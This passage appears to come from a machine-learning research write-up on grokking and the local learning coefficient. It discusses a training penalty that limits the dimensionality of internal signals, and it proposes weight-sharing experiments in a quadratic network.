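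*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) describes an intervention more closely related to the LLC. It adds a training penalty that suppresses variation in the network's internal signals outside a chosen subspace, so the signals use fewer dimensions. This made grokking up to 52 times faster in some settings, but stronger versions delayed or prevented generalization. Using fewer dimensions should often lower the LLC, as Hoogland and colleagues suspect it did in their regression transformer. But the penalty may also help by removing features used only for memorization, and a subspace that is too small may not contain the generalizing solution.

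In the quadratic network, researchers could change the LLC more directly by forcing groups of neurons to share input weights, which limits the number of distinct neurons. They could then compare networks with the same training loss and weight norm but different numbers of distinct neurons. This would also test whether the threshold of a few hundred neurons that the formulas imply is related to when the network generalizes.
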